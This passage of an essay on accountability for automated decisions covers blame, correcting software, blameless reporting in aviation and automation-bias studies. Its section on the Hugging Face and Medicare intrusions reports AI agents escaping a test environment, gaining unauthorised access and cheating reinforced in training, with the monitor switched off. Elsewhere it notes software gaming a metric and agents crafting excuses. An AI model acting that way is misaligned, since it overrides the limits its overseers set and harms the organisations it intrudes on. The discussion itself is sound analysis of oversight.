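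The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for choosing an arbitrator even when the arbitrator's decision is blameworthy, and that people often shouldn't have to answer for the outcome of a tragic choice anyway. If the second reply is right, the managers may deserve no blame whether or not they use the machine. The advantage of using it is then that it helps them and everyone else accept this.

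Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. His argument doesn't cover the claimant's case. She was entitled to support, so there was a right answer and the agency got it wrong. The argument would apply if the agency had one flat left and two families with equally strong claims, though drawing lots might work just as well.

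### Who corrects the machine

Retraining a machine for the public's benefit requires somebody to notice the fault, decide that it is worth fixing, pay for the work and check the result. That person may have little reason to do any of this well, and nobody can change a person directly the way they can change a machine.

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 200 people a year because their wages are irregular, costing them 100,000 each, or 20 million in total. A proper fix, with new data and thorough testing, would cost the developer 2 million. If complaints cost the developer only 50,000 a year, it is better off leaving the fault alone. If the complaints reach the newspapers, it can spend 20,000 on an exception for the one employer whose payslips the reporters have seen, and truthfully announce that it has corrected the system.

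Outsiders can see that a company has dismissed someone, but they usually can't tell whether retraining a system has fixed its fault unless somebody independent tests it. Replacing people with software also removes an obstacle to bad instructions. An insurer that wanted its doctors to reject valid claims would have to persuade them, and some would refuse, leak the instructions or worry about losing their licences. Engineers could build the same policy into software as a performance target without needing the doctors' cooperation.

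Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology take some action and letting it forestall demands for an account. Danaher recounts their example of Facebook, whose automated system had facilitated antisemitic advertising. Facebook promised to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had already happened, even though it controlled the system and profited from the advertisements. On a strict replacement view, Facebook's offer of correction without accountability ought to be enough.

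Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but thinks doing so is generally very hard. It is probably hard for Waymo, whose cars hit animals in public streets. It looks easier for a company whose software rejects people by private letter, particularly if those people are poor and have no other dealings with the company.

The replacement view is right that nobody needs to threaten the machine with punishment, and this also weakens the case for threatening a reviewer who adds little to its accuracy. But the people who build the machine, test it and decide whether to withdraw it still need incentives. Being able to correct the machine doesn't give them a reason to spend 2 million correcting a fault that costs them only 50,000.

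### Where the chain ends

Software could take over some of the correcting too. A second program might read tribunal rulings, look for patterns and retrain the first. But somebody would have to choose that program, decide what counts as an error and set how many errors trigger retraining. A third program could supervise the second, but somebody would have to make the same choices for it. The chain ends with whoever can change or stop the whole arrangement and whose own motives no engineer can rewrite. At present that is a person or an organisation of people.

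Holding the organisation accountable, without singling out individuals, may be enough for incentives, but it leaves a problem if a committee controls the off switch. If three executives vote unanimously to keep the software running, each can say that his vote made no difference.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines the gap as the set of outcomes for which no agent is individually responsible. It proves that, with perfect information, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". Roughly, this means that however events unfold, one agent at some stage decides the outcome alone. Giving a single executive the power to withdraw the software would meet this condition. The result identifies who could have prevented the outcome, but that person may not have been at fault, and he has no extra reason to act unless he expects consequences.

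*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that companies could deploy AI agents at scale with no responsible entity behind their activity. If such agents can do significant harm, it recommends finding ways for the state and third parties to hold to account either the agent or someone associated with it, such as its owner, if they can find one. An untraceable owner is as much a problem for the replacement view as for deterrence, because there may be nobody else who can retrain or withdraw the agent. Governments could require every agent to have a registered owner, but the agents that cause the most trouble may be the ones whose owners don't comply.

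### Faults that are hard to find and remove

Even a developer that wants to fix its software must first learn that something is wrong. A dead cat in the road is easy to notice, but a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one until somebody checks the file. The developer could train the software on refusals that tribunals have overturned, but those cases come only from people who appealed. And if the developer judges the software by how many of its refusals are overturned, the software can score better by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal.

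Retraining may also fail to remove a fault. As Matthias pointed out, engineers cannot simply find and delete the faulty rule in a system that learns from examples. They adjust the system with further examples, and it may then handle those correctly but still misread a pattern of irregular wages that the examples did not include. Testing can expose such errors but requires many cases. If engineers try 300 new files from people with irregular wages and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files without an error, and the files would have to resemble those that arrive later.

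Masley's 20 million representatives illustrate the great advantage of copies: one update can improve all of them. But they can also all share the same fault. Suppose an error affects 1 file in 20 and goes unnoticed for 60 working days. An official who handles 80 files a day would make it 240 times, and software doing the work of 100 officials would make it 24,000 times. The 100 officials would also make plenty of mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one.

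However, 24,000 identical errors should be easier to notice than the same number of unrelated ones, although Robodebt shows that noticing is not enough. The agency could also start by giving the software 1% of the claims, which would cut the errors over those 60 days to 240. The update that eventually removes the fault protects only later claimants, so somebody still has to find the earlier ones, reverse their refusals and compensate them.

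### Software that gives and demands accounts

Engineers might try to build accountability into machines that make decisions on their own. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) observe that most computer scientists treat AI as something for people to hold to account. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability themselves. Such an agent would keep records in case anyone asked, explain what it did, point out mitigating circumstances and demand explanations from other agents. They set out a research programme but have not built a complete system of this kind.

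Their main illustration is a hypothetical earthquake response in which a human operator oversees robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot and then meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and wounded people get worse. The operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new map. It replies that its rules allowed a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a large drone with the urgent supplies, and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later, several of those drones stop working. The supervisor finds that the operator postponed the maintenance without consulting a technician, and makes such consultation compulsory.

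The robot's answers were useful because they helped the operator find a bad rule. Nobody in the story punished a robot. But one of the operator's corrections caused the next failure, and a human had to answer for it.

Cranefield and Oren nevertheless expect sanctions to matter. They argue that a rational agent will devote more resources to the goals it is accountable for, to avoid a penalty. They also expect it to be free of the excessive caution that accountability can produce in people, which they attribute to human psychology. That seems doubtful, because a reviewer who approves every difficult claim to avoid reprimands may be responding rationally to a badly designed penalty, and a rational machine could do the same.

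Whether a sanction is more than a training signal depends on who controls the agent. If a mission's operator can rewrite a robot's goals, doing so is simpler than penalising the robot. But if the robot belongs to another country, the operator may have no access to its software. The operator can still threaten to exclude it from the mission, and an agent that plans ahead can take the threat into account. The threat can therefore change what the agent does before anything has gone wrong and without retraining, whereas a training signal has to be applied first. In that respect, the sanction does perform the incentive role.

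Exclusion performs that role only if it would set back some goal that the designers gave the agent. People mostly dislike fines and exclusion without being designed to, but a designer could build an agent that is indifferent to both. If the fine came from the owner's bank account, the owner would have a reason to care, but the agent still might not. This kind of sanction also does little for the blame role. The agent may avoid delays because they are expensive, but on Strawson's account people who resent an injury want some regard for themselves, and a price on delays doesn't provide it.

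An agent that responds to sanctions might also learn to avoid them by giving better excuses. Cranefield and Oren describe an old distinction between financial accounts, which an auditor checks against clear standards, and political accounts, which are meant to persuade. They propose testing whether an agent's account soundly explains its observed behaviour. Without such a test, an inquiry would do better to rely on the agent's logs than on its explanation of them.

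## The no-blame view: fear of punishment hides the errors that prevention needs

The first person to notice a fault is often the one whose mistake exposed it. A reviewer in the benefits office confirms a refusal on Monday and realises on Tuesday that the software had counted irregular wages as a second income. If she tells her manager, he can look for the same error in hundreds of other files, but she has a good reason to say nothing if she expects a reprimand. Supporters of the no-blame view think accountability should above all prevent the next failure, and that punishing honest mistakes undermines this because it leads people to hide what investigators need to know. Bovens's learning standard also requires feedback, but the no-blame view adds that fear of punishment stops people from giving it.

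### Slips and the conditions behind them

The view comes from researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and other hazardous work. *Human error: models and management* (2000), by the psychologist James Reason, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. Under the person approach, an organisation looks for whoever was careless or forgetful and disciplines or retrains them. Under the system approach, it expects any workforce to make mistakes and investigates why its defences failed to stop this one.

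Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Some holes are active failures, meaning slips by people in direct contact with the work, such as the reviewer's click. Others are latent conditions, such as the quota of eighty files, which can go unnoticed for years. Harm occurs when the holes line up. If three checks each independently miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If a rushed schedule makes all three miss the same files, one in ten does. Dismissing the reviewer leaves her successor with the same schedule. Reason cited a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless.

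Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that people generally do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they can see and what they are trying to achieve. An investigator who knows that the claimant lost her flat will see the odd payslip as an obvious warning, but to the reviewer it was one of hundreds of documents that day. The investigator needs the reviewer's honest account to learn why she passed over it, and she may not give one if it could get her fired.

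The claim that most failures have causes in the system doesn't show that nobody was at fault, because an investigator can nearly always trace a failure one step further back. The reviewer works under a quota that the manager set, and the manager could point in turn to the budget. The case for withholding punishment therefore rests mainly on the claim that fear of punishment leads people to conceal errors.

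### When it pays to own up

Suppose the reviewer would lose 30,000 in pay and prospects if the agency blamed her for the error, and there is a 5% chance that anyone will trace it to her if she keeps quiet. Silence then costs her 1,500 on average, and owning up costs her 30,000. Doubling the penalty gives her more reason to keep quiet, since silence would cost 3,000 on average and owning up would cost 60,000.

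The agency could add a penalty for concealment. She would pay it only if someone traced the error, so it would have to exceed 570,000, or 19 times the original penalty, to make reporting cheaper than hiding. If half of all hidden errors came to light, it would have to exceed only 30,000. The cheaper solution is to waive the original penalty for people who report. Reporting then costs her nothing and saves her an expected 1,500.

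If the agency abolished the penalty, she could report without risk but would gain nothing by it, and she has eighty files to get through. A waiver benefits only people who would otherwise face a penalty. An amnesty for those who report is therefore a different policy from never punishing anyone, though "no blame" can mean either.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known amnesty is in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, began a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to say more if the regulator could not identify them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms.

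Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. NASA time-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes details that could identify anyone mentioned in the report, then promptly warns the FAA of any urgent danger. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish people. According to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

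The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who watched the aircraft on radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
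- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. It also sends both kinds of report to the FAA, with the names still attached. So the scheme protects people who report mistakes only if no accident resulted.

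The third condition also limits how much the waiver weakens deterrence. Since the FAA can still record the violation, a pilot who commits another within five years cannot count on a second waiver. Lawyers at AOPA, an association of American pilots, still tell members to file because a waiver "can keep us flying" (*NASA's potentially complicating caveat*). Their advice suggests that pilots file at least partly out of self-interest, as the reviewer's calculation would predict. Airlines run similar programmes with the FAA and often with the unions. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators.

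### Inquiries that leave fault to others

Aviation separates the people who explain an accident from the people who punish anyone for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for accident investigation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still hear the underlying facts and reach their own conclusions, so victims can still sue, but they have to prove their claims without the report.

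Software companies have borrowed the idea for system failures. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google's engineers recommended it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). After an outage, the people involved write down what they did and when, what they could see, and what they expected to happen. Reviewers assume that these people meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then list the contributing causes and assign each repair to someone. The engineers may still have to explain an embarrassing decision in detail. In Bovens's terms, the forum still asks questions and passes judgement, but the consequences are changes to the system rather than penalties for the engineers.

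Writers on management often tell a story about Toyota, in which any worker who spots a defect can pull a cord to stop the assembly line, and the supervisor thanks them for it. The story illustrates the no-blame attitude well, but it is weak evidence for the effect of thanking workers, because Toyota's factories also differed from their rivals' in many other ways.

### Do more people report, and does it help?

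The first half of the no-blame case is that people report more when they expect no punishment. In 2001, a Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity if they reported an incident promptly, except in cases of accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation group GAIN, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That increase is too large to attribute to chance or to a sudden decline in safety. But the law also made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable, so the increase reflects the combined effect of immunity and a duty to report.

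Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) measured how many injuries went unreported by comparing insurance records with the official injury logs of 38 contractors in the American construction industry. Contractors whose workers described a poor safety climate had left about 81% of recordable injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% where the climate was good. Safety climate also includes factors other than fear of punishment, such as training and management's interest in safety, so the comparison is consistent with the claim that fear leads to concealment but doesn't prove it.

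The evidence that more reporting then reduces harm is much weaker. Howell and colleagues (2015) analysed about 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals and found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality. Reporting could still be useful, since a high rate may reflect either candid staff or a dangerous hospital, and the two effects could cancel out. Amy Edmondson met the same difficulty in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. The better-led units had more recorded errors, apparently because nurses there were willing to discuss them.

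The best evidence on outcomes comes from airlines, though it concerns near misses in general rather than reports of them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. That is discouraging for a reporting scheme whose main attraction is collecting minor incidents that nobody would otherwise hear about.

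A report can prevent harm only if somebody reads it, recognises the pattern and pays for a repair. The Robodebt tribunals produced plenty of good information, but the department continued the scheme. Removing penalties deals with only one obstacle to learning.

### Just culture

Many safety researchers themselves reject a blanket amnesty. In what they call a just culture, an organisation punishes recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. James Reason made this part of his account of a safe organisation, and a 2014 European regulation on reporting in civil aviation adopts it. The regulation protects staff whose actions matched their experience and training, but it does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

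One reason for keeping sanctions is that people ignore rules that nobody enforces. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American doctors prominent in patient safety, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that their field had taken no blame too far. Many hospitals still had hand-washing rates between 30% and 70%, years after it was well known that clean hands prevent infections. Doctors who repeatedly ignore the rule are not just making a slip. Wachter and Pronovost proposed that hospitals first make washing easy and train everyone, then temporarily suspend from patient care those who keep ignoring the rule.

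David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, sorts conduct into three kinds. Someone who makes a simple error deserves support. Someone who drifts into a risky habit, either because they don't see the risk or because they believe it is justified, needs coaching. Only a person who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk deserves punishment. The manager who read the memo about irregular wages and put it aside for the sake of his productivity figures would probably be in this last group.

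For harder cases, Reason recommends a substitution test, which means considering whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If most reviewers skim bank statements when they have six minutes a file, disciplining one of them makes little sense, and the manager should look at the quota. But the test excuses any bad practice that has become common, even when nobody in a department checks anything.

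Dekker's objection in *Just Culture* (2007) is more basic. He thinks people draw the line between honest mistakes and recklessness, rather than discover it. They do so after the event, often knowing how badly things turned out, so it matters who draws it. A manager who judges the reviewer is also judging the effects of his own quota. A prosecutor may know little about the work, and an employer's promise of leniency does not bind her. Dekker would rather involve people who know the job and settle beforehand who will decide. He has since argued for starting with who was hurt, what they need and who has a duty to provide it. That brings the claimant back into consideration, whom a confidential report to a safety office could easily leave out.

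An organization can withhold punishment and still tell people that what happened was partly up to them. Gogoshin reports Daniel Dennett's view that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain control and become less likely to have another. A pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA is arguably taking responsibility in this way.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards reduced, but no person had told the agents to attack another company.

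OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several weaknesses that coincided. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. When related activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and testing resumed.

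Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, in a statement it kept updating during the month (OpenAI, 2026). It was slower to release details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on.

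A 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day that focused on how the agents had worked together. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning in May and most of the response to the outage fell outside that week. Dekker's worry about who draws the line applies to the scope of the inquiry, because OpenAI chose which of its decisions outsiders would examine.

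*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's report contained none of its employees' reasoning. A blameless review would normally include that reasoning, and could do so without naming anyone. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the team that saw the signs in May was afraid to raise them, raised them and got no answer, or thought them unimportant, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

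Attributing a failure to systems rather than individuals can also suit the people in charge. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own drew criticism away from OpenAI, whose staff had chosen to turn off the safeguards (WTOP News, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026).

Still, the company paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring to more training and tests. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Other developers learned from the disclosure too. Its rival Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its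 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI reviewed past activity and found an earlier intrusion. In June an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent reached some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. The two disclosures went very differently.

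| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | From about 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI identified its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Late September, by the prime minister |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the Australian side from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

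The Australian government then set up a taskforce for a rapid review, and its digital intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, helped with a forensic investigation. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, and he apologised. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the police did not open an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

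### Did the prospect of penalties help?

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia what it had found. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, so OpenAI faced no penalty for late notice. It is less clear whether fear of other consequences, such as lawsuits or bad publicity, held the company back. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff rather than ministers. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from OpenAI itself, whose motives are in doubt.

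OpenAI's quick disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already gone public and silence would probably have failed. thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing quickly once it knew, but notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to the authorities. The Medicare breach was closer to the reviewer's position. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI sent the email anyway, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that fear of punishment leads people to hide errors, though the company was already under close scrutiny after July.

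Public criticism seems to have sped up disclosure. When OpenAI discovered another intrusion, affecting the New South Wales government, it gave notice within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. But Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring, and the company had also adopted a policy of notifying before it had all the facts. On this evidence, consequences did more to speed up disclosure than to delay it, but there are only three cases, none involving a serious legal penalty.

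Australia's plans would properly test whether fear of punishment discourages companies from reporting errors. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. These include reporting deadlines and possible criminal penalties, among them penalties for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by AI systems. No duty exists yet, and the legislation is due in 2027. A new offence by itself would make it riskier to admit errors, just as doubling the reviewer's penalty did, so companies' willingness to report will depend heavily on what they get in return. Those that report in time can expect some protection.

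According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the parliamentary committee's final report, regulators would not be able to use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The FAA works on a similar principle. It will be harder to apply to AI companies, because a regulator who learns of an incident only from the company's report has no separate record, such as a radar track, to use as evidence, and lawyers will argue over whether any later evidence was independent of the report.

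A deadline also needs enforcing. The law already gave Services Australia 30 days to assess its own possible data breaches, but it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

The committee's protection covers what companies tell the authorities, but in May the information was still inside OpenAI, with a team that had seen an agent do something it shouldn't. A scheme like the one in American aviation, which lets individuals report to NASA, would have let a member of that team report it outside the company. An engineer at an AI company who sees an agent misbehave in future would need a similar promise of protection, made to her personally by someone other than her employer.

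## Does accountability make people check a machine's work more carefully?

An agency that puts an accountable reviewer between its software and the public assumes that she will check more carefully because she may have to answer for the result. If she doesn't, her approval delays the decision and puts her name on file without protecting anyone. Her role is to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking independently. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal makes a commission error.

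Professional training doesn't remove automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that experience doesn't reliably protect pilots either.

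### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Much of the early research used a simple flight simulator. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave 6 instructions that the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

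On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still improved performance overall, with students who had it giving about 89 correct responses over all 100 events, against 84 for students without it.

Inattention seems to explain these errors, and it is the kind of fault that accountability might correct. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain them, because the students put its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, and followed it anyway. The biased users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, by contrast, overestimate how often the machine is right.

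Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students in a simulated cockpit. They made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, some for a narrower part of the job, such as responding quickly or tracking the target, and others for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for the narrower tasks did not bring the same benefit. This suggests that accountability can make reviewers more careful, but is less likely to help a reviewer whose manager asks only whether she finished eighty files.

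A later experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% of the time for others. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who were not accountable.

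Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But when the researchers analysed the data afterwards, they found that pilots who reported an inner sense of accountability double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

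The second finding is weaker than the first, because the researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, whatever anyone tells them. Summaries of this research can hide the difference between the two findings. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people in two groups who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported the same of students and commercial pilots. An agency that requires its reviewers to be interviewed still can't dictate whether they feel accountable.

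Accountability may have diminishing returns, which could explain why the results for students and pilots differ. A student in a laboratory normally doesn't have to answer to anyone for missing a gauge, so the prospect of an interview is a large change. A pilot already has a licence, an employer and passengers to think about, so a researcher's questions add little. If so, the student experiments overstate what an agency would gain by adding accountability to a job that already carries some.

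### When having to explain improves thought

Decades of research on accountability outside automation help explain why results vary. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. For accountability to have this effect, people should learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should also care more about how they reached their judgement than about how it turned out.

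Accountability is more likely to make people careful if they know about it before they see the evidence, because people defend what they have already decided. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people who read the evidence in a criminal case gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling them beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict removed this effect, but telling them after they had read the evidence did not. A reviewer usually reads the software's mark first, so she may give it too much weight unless she already knows she will have to justify her decision.

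The audience's views matter because agreeing with a known opinion is easier than thinking. Someone who knows what her manager wants to hear can just prepare that answer. If she doesn't know, she has to anticipate several objections, and so consider the evidence from more than one side. People held accountable for outcomes tend to defend a choice that led to a bad result, and may persist with it even as it fails, whereas people who must explain their method have a reason to improve it.

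Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can strengthen a bias if the biased choice is the easiest one to defend. This is a serious concern when people review a machine's work, because agreeing with an approved system is usually easy to defend. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that clinicians may defer more to automated outputs if they worry about having to defend their decisions, though it notes that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

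Suppose a reviewer expects to lose career prospects worth 10,000 if she wrongly overrides the software's refusal, because the mistake is hers alone, but only 2,000 if she wrongly confirms it. If p is the chance that the software is wrong, overriding is safer for her only when 2,000p is more than 10,000(1 − p), or when p exceeds 83%. She will therefore knowingly confirm some refusals that are more likely wrong than right. Multiplying both penalties by ten would not change this threshold, so the agency would have to change their ratio to lower it.

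Researchers have seldom tested these conditions with machines. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation. These were the ones with students, and he overlooked the study of pilots. In his own experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an AI agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment.

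The players who expected an interview shared more resources with the agent, but the two players' combined score did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of being watched, because the players in the other group thought that nobody was watching.

### Doctors and statements of responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave doctors in China ten written cases from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis only if it differed from the model's.

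Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups, which received different statements about who was responsible. They analysed the 96 doctors who passed the attention checks.

| Group (24 doctors each) | What the doctors read | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final diagnosis | 59.6% | 0.193 |
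| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | When the two disagree, the doctor should verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The full-responsibility group is closest to a reviewer whose agency tells her that the decision is hers, and it did no better than the control group. With 24 doctors in each group, that finding is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 10. The result is also weak evidence about accountability in Bovens's sense, because the doctors were only told that they were responsible, which they presumably believed already. They had no forum that would question them and no consequences to expect.

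Under equal responsibility, accuracy was almost 10 points lower than in the control group, though this difference could be chance (P = .07). The gap between confidence and accuracy was also larger, and the evidence for that difference is stronger. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility with a machine may lead doctors to relax, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

The dynamic group's gain of 12.5 points (confidence interval about 4 to 21) is the most encouraging result for accountable review. But besides being reminded of their responsibility, doctors in this group saw the AI system's confidence level and were told to verify the information, according to the protocol filed with the trial registry ISRCTN. Either of these additions could have improved accuracy without the reminder.

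The doctors in this group endorsed the machine's reasoning and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. Initial accuracy was similar in all four groups, so the gain must have come from those changes. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, which seems likely on examination questions, some of the gain may reflect greater willingness to follow it. That can't be the whole explanation, because doctors in the equal-responsibility group changed their diagnoses about as often but finished 22 points lower. Perhaps the dynamic group used the displayed confidence to make better choices about when to switch. But 22 points is a surprisingly large difference for a few sentences on a screen to produce, and the result needs replication.

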